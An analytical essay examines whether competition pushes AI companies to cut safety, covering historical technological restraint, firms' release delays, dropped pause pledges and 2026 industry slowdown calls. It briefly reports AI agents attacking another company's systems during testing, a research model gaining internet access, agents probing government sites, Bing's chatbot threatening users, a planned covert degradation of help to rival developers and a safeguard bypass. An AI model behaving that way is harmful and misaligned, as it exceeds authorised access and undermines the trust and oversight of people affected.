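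Belfield thinks that the false alarm over a missile gap brought the ICBM build-up forward by about five years. That seems to overstate its effect, since the United States had already made its first ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. A draft CIA paper of 1968, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, likewise says that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The stronger evidence is that Kennedy's administration knew by the end of 1961 that America was ahead, and still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Better information about the rival came too late to undo commitments that the Air Force, Congress and the manufacturers wanted to keep.

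Governments can also underestimate their rivals, as the surprise over the first Soviet atomic bomb shows, so a government that always discounted its fears would sometimes be wrong. It is still useful to find out what a rival is doing before spending heavily to beat it, and to ask who benefits from a frightening estimate.

### Collections of restraint

Two research projects have tried to look beyond the famous cases. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, described one in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* (2022), first published on a legal forum as *Paths Untaken*. He searched for technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them promising or even inevitable. He had listed about 160 candidates, but said many needed much more investigation.

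Maas lists Japan's ban on firearms, which lasted about 250 years, along with nuclear-powered aircraft, a planned Soviet computer network and a bomb proposed by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Cost or bureaucratic infighting stopped some of these technologies, and treaties or public pressure stopped others. In several cases, no rival stood to gain from the restraint. Japan's rulers had already defeated their domestic enemies and kept most foreigners out, and a country with thousands of ordinary hydrogen bombs gains little from adding a gigantic one.

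His most relevant example is the spread of nuclear weapons. Maas counts between 31 and 38 countries that pursued or considered them, but most gave up, and only nine have them today. The incentive was strong because a bomb promised safety from invasion, and several of these countries had hostile neighbours. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with weapons programmes stayed outside it. For many American allies, Washington's promise to defend them was a substitute for a bomb, and Washington carried much of the cost. A smaller number of countries without such a protector, including Sweden, also gave up their programmes.

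AI Impacts, a research group, set a stricter standard. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then investigated three promising ones: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet, for instance by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere), and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. They also listed plausible cases that they did not investigate, including CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons.

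Rick Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, 2023) summarizes several cases. Geoengineering might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits for a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. American safety rules made nuclear power stations ten times as expensive to build. In medicine, review boards are blamed for approving a trial that goes wrong, but hardly at all for blocking one that would have saved lives. Korzekwa concludes that social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when the norms support enforced rules.

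He acknowledges the main weakness himself. Society would gain from these technologies, but it is unclear who could have profited, so the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A second problem is more serious for the race premise: these cases involved temptation without much of a race. Rules and norms held back all the leading drug companies, so a company that skipped risky trials did not lose its market to one that ran them. A country that refuses to cool the planet still gets the benefit if another country does it.

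### Are these cases too easy?

The incentive to build AI is larger than almost anything in these collections. CFCs were a side business for DuPont, while AI is all that OpenAI or Anthropic sells, and investors have put far more money into it than they had when Korzekwa wrote. Maas accepts the point, observing that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to pay off and had no profitable uses in the meantime, and that AI has many such uses.

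In most of the successful cases, rivals held back only part of a technology. Biologists postponed two kinds of experiment, and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. A frontier developer that delays training a more powerful model can still sell its current one as a partial substitute, at least until a competitor offers something better. A limit on the most dangerous step is therefore closer to these precedents than a ban on AI would be, and they give more reason to hope that such a limit could work.

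Monitoring is a more serious difficulty. Restraint lasted longest where the restricted activity left detectable fallout or traces in the air, and it broke down worst where the activity could be hidden in a few buildings. Korzekwa notes that a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objected to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability.

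Carlsmith answers that advanced AI depends on huge amounts of computing power from a specific supply chain, which gives governments something physical to control. That leverage would shrink if developers learned to build advanced AI with less computing power. Monitoring can also improve quickly. In 1959 American analysts were guessing at the Soviet missile force from speeches and test flights, and three years later they had photographs. Better monitoring of AI might likewise make governments willing to sign an agreement that nobody trusts now, though satellite photographs can't show what a computer is calculating.

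Much of this restraint was only delay, as sceptics point out. The gene-splicing pause ended within a year, and the hydrogen bomb was not delayed at all. The value of a delay depends on how people use it. The biologists used theirs to breed bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so work resumed with a new protection. Opponents of geoengineering, by contrast, say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also block the experiments needed to show it. A pause in AI development could have the same defect if it stopped safety researchers from studying advanced models.

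The last objection, which Maas makes, is that the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was, because people remember the hydrogen bomb but forget weapons that were never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He is probably right about both. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he argues against dismissing evidence from premodern societies just because they had no industry, though we can learn little from most of them about companies that release a new product every few months.

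The collections are also biased, because researchers who look for restraint will find it, and some of their cases will be technologies that were simply bad. Electric cars lost to petrol ones in the early twentieth century, which Maas puts down partly to ideas about masculinity, but their batteries were also heavy and their range was short. Neither project started from a list of all the technologies that rivals badly wanted and counted how many were held back, so the cases can refute the claim that rivals never show restraint, but they can't be used to estimate how often they do.

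## What have AI firms done when speed and safety conflicted?

If the race premise is right, an AI company with a close rival should test less, release sooner and drop promises that would slow it down. A company that holds back should lose ground to one that doesn't. Between 2022 and June 2026, AI companies sometimes behaved this way and sometimes did not, and when they did, competition was rarely the only plausible reason.

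### Two models that waited

Anthropic trained the first version of its AI model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research because the company did not want to speed up the industry. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August but released it only in March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had probed it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI wrote in its safety document for GPT-4 that it waited partly because it worried about a race in which safety standards fall. It had asked forecasters how the launch might affect such a race. They thought waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI went ahead.

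Neither delay eased the competition. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used an older model. *The Atlantic* later reported that executives had rushed the release partly because they had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, OpenAI hurried to beat a company that had decided not to go first, because OpenAI had no reliable way of knowing Anthropic's plans. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on the day GPT-4 came out, explaining that Claude was no longer so far ahead of publicly available AI.

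Both companies also had business reasons to wait. OpenAI spent part of the time teaching GPT-4 to follow instructions, which made it easier to sell, and no competitor was close enough for the delay to do it much harm. Anthropic was a small research company without a product, but it still gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch. Anthropic never caught up with ChatGPT among ordinary consumers, but it became a leading developer despite waiting several months.

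### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google had developed a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. In December 2022 its executives told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. That month *The New York Times* reported that managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January the newspaper described a company presentation about a "green lane" for quicker reviews and changing how much risk Google would accept.

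Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it. It also reported that the manager responsible for reviewing AI risks had overruled members of her team, who thought Bard could cause harm. She said she had passed the concerns on to senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch.

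This is one of the better cases for the race premise, because Google changed how it treated much the same technology within a few months after a rival launched ChatGPT. But the launch also showed that millions of people would put up with a chatbot that made things up, so Google had less reason to fear for its reputation. A company might relax its standards for that reason even if it did not expect to lose any customers.

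Microsoft's Bing had only about 3 percent of the search market. Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later, according to *The New York Times*. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had also tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Bing's chatbot threatened users after its public launch in February 2023. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

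Microsoft's haste looks more like ambition than fear. No competitor was about to take away a market that Microsoft hardly had, although game theory treats a missed gain the same as a loss. The harm was also small and easy to reverse. Executives willing to launch a rude chatbot and fix it later might be more careful with a system that could cause a disaster.

### Shorter tests and late safety reports

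Some of OpenAI's testers had six months to test GPT-4, but by April 2025 some had only days to test new models, the *Financial Times* reported, and people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. The Decoder described the revised procedure as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

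This is close to a before-and-after comparison within one company. OpenAI gave testers months when it was well ahead, and days when Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers were close behind. The shorter tests weren't necessarily worse, since OpenAI had gained experience and many of its later releases were smaller steps than GPT-4. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into the work. Automated tests are a poor substitute for a long search because they mostly find dangers that somebody has already thought of.

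In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework, its published rules for which safeguards each danger requires. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

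There is a reasonable safety argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company protects few people by withholding the same help. But the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. If several developers adopted the same rule, one reckless release could lower all their standards.

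Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 without the safety report that companies usually publish with a new model. It called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short report three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In 2023 Google had promised the White House to publish such reports for significant new models.

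The race premise predicts that a firm will release its product before the paperwork, as Google did, but this is weak evidence that Google sacrificed safety. It could have run the tests and been slow to publish the report. Writing up tests takes little effort compared with training a model, so even a small fine might have made Google publish on time.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures could not keep up. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

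Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case when it asked others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, the think tank RAND had described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

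Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful would set the industry's pace and more responsible companies could no longer do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

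This is Anthropic's own statement of step 5 of the race premise, that competitors overtake whoever holds back. But Anthropic was acting on a loss that it expected but had not yet suffered. The pledge had stood for more than two years without forcing a pause. When the policy required stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, Anthropic introduced them and considered the burden reasonable. It then dropped the pledge before anyone could find out how far a pause would set it back.

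A company with no rivals would also face uncertain tests and unattainable security, but it could wait. Anthropic still promises to wait in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can match them. By its own account, then, whether Anthropic delays depends on whether less careful competitors have similar models or soon will.

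Money may also have mattered. Investors had put $30 billion into Anthropic earlier that month, and a long pause could have cost them a lot. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation but not a wrong one. He added that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

The new promises resemble the strategy of a player in an assurance game, who will be careful if the others are. They depend on evidence that is hard to get, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If every company waits for proof that the others are being careful, no company will be the first to take precautions.

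### A model held back for two months

Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far more capable than its previous best. It decided not to sell the model to the general public, which the race premise does not predict.

Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, a skill attackers could also have used. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic limited access to 11 launch partners, including its competitor Google, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this, according to its *System Card* (2026). The company had loosened that policy shortly before.

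*Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported sceptics' suspicion that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers, along with the company's answer that its motive was purely safety. The terms of access favour the company's account. Anthropic allowed its partners to use Mythos only for cybersecurity, and a company that was merely short of capacity could have limited the number of customers without limiting what they did. If there was a shortage, though, Anthropic would have given up fewer sales by restricting access.

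Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues instead that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons, but that they also tend to suit its business. For example, Anthropic at first planned for Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos it later sold to the public, to give worse help to anyone developing advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but the measure would also have hindered its competitors. It soon agreed to tell users when this happened.

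Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company credited the release to better safeguards, which block requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity and usually pass them to a weaker model. She also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Better safeguards may have made the release possible, and the planned share sale may have given the company a reason to release the model soon.

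Anthropic seems to have kept its lead despite holding Mythos back for two months. Stratechery's author found Fable much more impressive than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which suggests the lead was longer than the delay. That fits the argument that how cautious a developer can be depends on how far ahead it is.

The restriction delayed sales but not work on the next model, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, the day the company dropped its pledge. Before giving staff wide access, Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review of its behaviour, which it had never done before.

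A few days after the public launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The government later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also had OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners before its public launch in July. The government was therefore able to hold back both companies within weeks, although neither had been willing to promise a pause on its own.

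### Would a rival accept what Anthropic refused?

People who take on risky work often say that a less careful competitor would do it if they refused. A dispute with the US Defense Department tested this claim in early 2026.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, but it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a strategy memo signed in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The department threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct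 private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the department. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the department's terms a few days earlier. The department had replacements for Anthropic almost at once, as step 5 predicts.

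But OpenAI denied accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier one, and it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI also told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

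The result of the test therefore depends on whether OpenAI's limits are real. The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had offered no proof. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance misleading at best. Altman had written that the department already reflects these principles "in law and policy", but a government can change both. If the limits only repeat current law, OpenAI accepted roughly what Anthropic had refused. If they go further, Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a minimum standard that OpenAI also kept.

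Most of the pressure in this case came from the customer. Rivals made it easier for the department to walk away, but only the government could threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Anthropic received the formal supply-chain label on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the label applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts, that it left the vast majority of customers unaffected, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* describes the company as already back in negotiations that week. The refusal was expensive, but three months later Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

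Anthropic's limits also allowed a great deal of military use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that interviewers asked Amodei about his company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually dropped earlier bans on military work. That looks like a race to the bottom, although government money and a belief in defending democracies could have led each company to the same decision.

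### From single cases to scores

Outsiders learn about only some of these decisions. Companies announce when they hold back, and employees leak stories of rushed work, but hardly anyone hears about a test that a team skipped without consequences or a model that a company chose not to train. The stated reasons are also self-serving, because a company sounds less greedy when it blames its rivals and more responsible when it cites safety. Every frontier developer has had rivals since ChatGPT's release, so none can serve as a comparison for the others. It is also hard to judge a decision by its outcome, because a release that did no harm may have been safe or the company may have been lucky.

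Studies that put the same questions to many companies avoid some of these problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently answered the questions for each company, using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

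The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The companies racing hardest therefore scored best on keeping their promises, which fits poorly with a simple version of the race premise. But the commitments also suited those companies better, since many of the others mostly use models they didn't train.

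All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. The companies scored an average of 17 percent on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences. None of the commitments set a minimum time for testing or required a company to withhold a model, so the study cannot show whether companies would keep a promise if doing so meant losing their lead.

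For the Future of Life Institute's more recent index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. They used 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
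| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Yet it scored all four slightly higher than a year before. The institute had changed some indicators and reviewers, so the small increases mean little, but the scores do not suggest that safety work collapsed. The companies published fuller safety frameworks while weakening or dropping the promise most likely to slow them down. This fits a narrower version of the race premise, in which competition mainly removes safety measures that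 take a lot of time.

Being behind does not explain the scores very well. xAI trailed the leaders and fell from fourth place to seventh, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. But Meta, which also trailed the leaders, rose from sixth place in the winter edition to fourth.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safeguards. These objections apply more to the grades themselves than to the comparison over time, since the institute applied a similar standard to most of the same companies in both years. A more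 serious problem with the comparison is that the index relies mainly on what companies publish, so a company could have raised its score by writing longer reports even if it spent less time on tests.

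## What did the 2026 pauses and calls to slow down show?

Before July 2026, AI companies that held back usually delayed releasing a model they had already trained. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted or postponed training, and the heads of several rival companies agreed that the whole industry should slow down.

### The calls to slow down

In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

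Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, so some of the signatories were in a position to slow their own companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists among the criticisms that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but hoped that developers would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

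OpenAI acted first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for concern. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that summer, and its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

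The pause may not have delayed Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards for release. By 11 September it was on sale, and use was so heavy that OpenAI closed its $200 plan to new subscribers to save computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also reported that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

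Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was his fear that agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argued that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

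He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all agreed within hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to let evaluators in. That promise went further than agreeing with an essay, which requires no action, and it is how a player in an assurance game would behave.

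### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the second needs an agreement between competitors, which could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the old ones, much as they would under a cartel.

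Antitrust enforcers have good reason to distrust companies that agree to go slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Safety is not a legal defence for agreements that restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. This argument was close to the race premise, and the Supreme Court rejected it. The Court held that such arguments should be made to Congress, which can exempt an industry from antitrust law.

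Even an offer to cooperate can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a public call with investors to signal that the company would end a price war if its main rival did the same. An AI company that announced "we will wait if you will" would be sending a similar signal about speed, and companies in an assurance game need to exchange that kind of message.

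Common testing standards are easier to defend than limits on progress. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption before working on safety, and David Sacks opposed giving the companies legal protection. But for several companies to limit progress together, they would probably need either an exemption or a law that sets the same limit for everyone.

President Trump had already rejected the call for a slowdown and showed little interest in such a law. Later in September, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

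### A second pause, and then new models

By then OpenAI had again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and explained that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Condon reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Training resumed without a live internet connection.

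On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can help companies trust one another, but they do not slow AI development by themselves.

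Meanwhile AI kept improving. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many tests. The previous record was 169, held by the first Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain was roughly four months' progress, and it came about two months after the first Astra's release. This is a poor test of the pauses' effect, because companies may have done much of the training before September.

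METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had better evidence, because Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. In early November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. ABC News reported the estimate under the headline *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

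Investors did not seem to expect a slowdown either. AI stocks fell when the chief executives called for one in September, but on 19 November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public share sale on record. OpenAI had put off its own sale for the rest of the year while it worked on safety.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of progress.

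He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the alignment of its models and the security of their weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from developing and running models to alignment and related work. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, reported that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

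Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to interrupt the cycle in which each model immediately speeds up work on the next. In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it was risking half of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

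The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement. Lifland's median estimate is that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's less noticed promise of a 14-day wait could matter more than the six weeks that made headlines.

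Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the shorter wait. In an earlier post he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. He now thought he should have written 85 instead. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, as he supposes, waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks in all, which is a long time for a product team but very little for a researcher trying to solve alignment.

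OpenAI made a different proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of limits and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

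On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it captures badly. The two leading companies were discussing limits in public within a week but had not agreed on what to limit.

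### The race to the top

Amodei's general answer to the race premise is a "race to the top", which he thinks a careful company can start in several ways. Other developers can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Good practices also attract staff, customers and favourable coverage, which rivals then want too.

In his most specific example, Amodei asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the same practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

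There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. But the same companies later weakened their promises to pause, so imitation can weaken safety as well as strengthen it. The pressure to imitate should be strongest for practices that job candidates can see and that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a document. It helps less with a long delay, because a company that copies one loses time relative to companies that refuse.

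Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this his main objection. He argues that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that a company can also influence its rivals from second place, so it may not need to lead to get the benefits. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

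A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety and published on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed it, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to advance faster. They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic's defenders can reply that other companies would build such systems anyway. But that reply assumes that one company's restraint would not stop the race, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one company's example can change what the others do.

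Karpf's complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is about who sets the rules. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf argues that bank supervisors can do their job because governments require banks to admit them and can impose large fines. But evaluators whom a company invites in can end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. They may also hope for a much better-paid job with the company they are examining.

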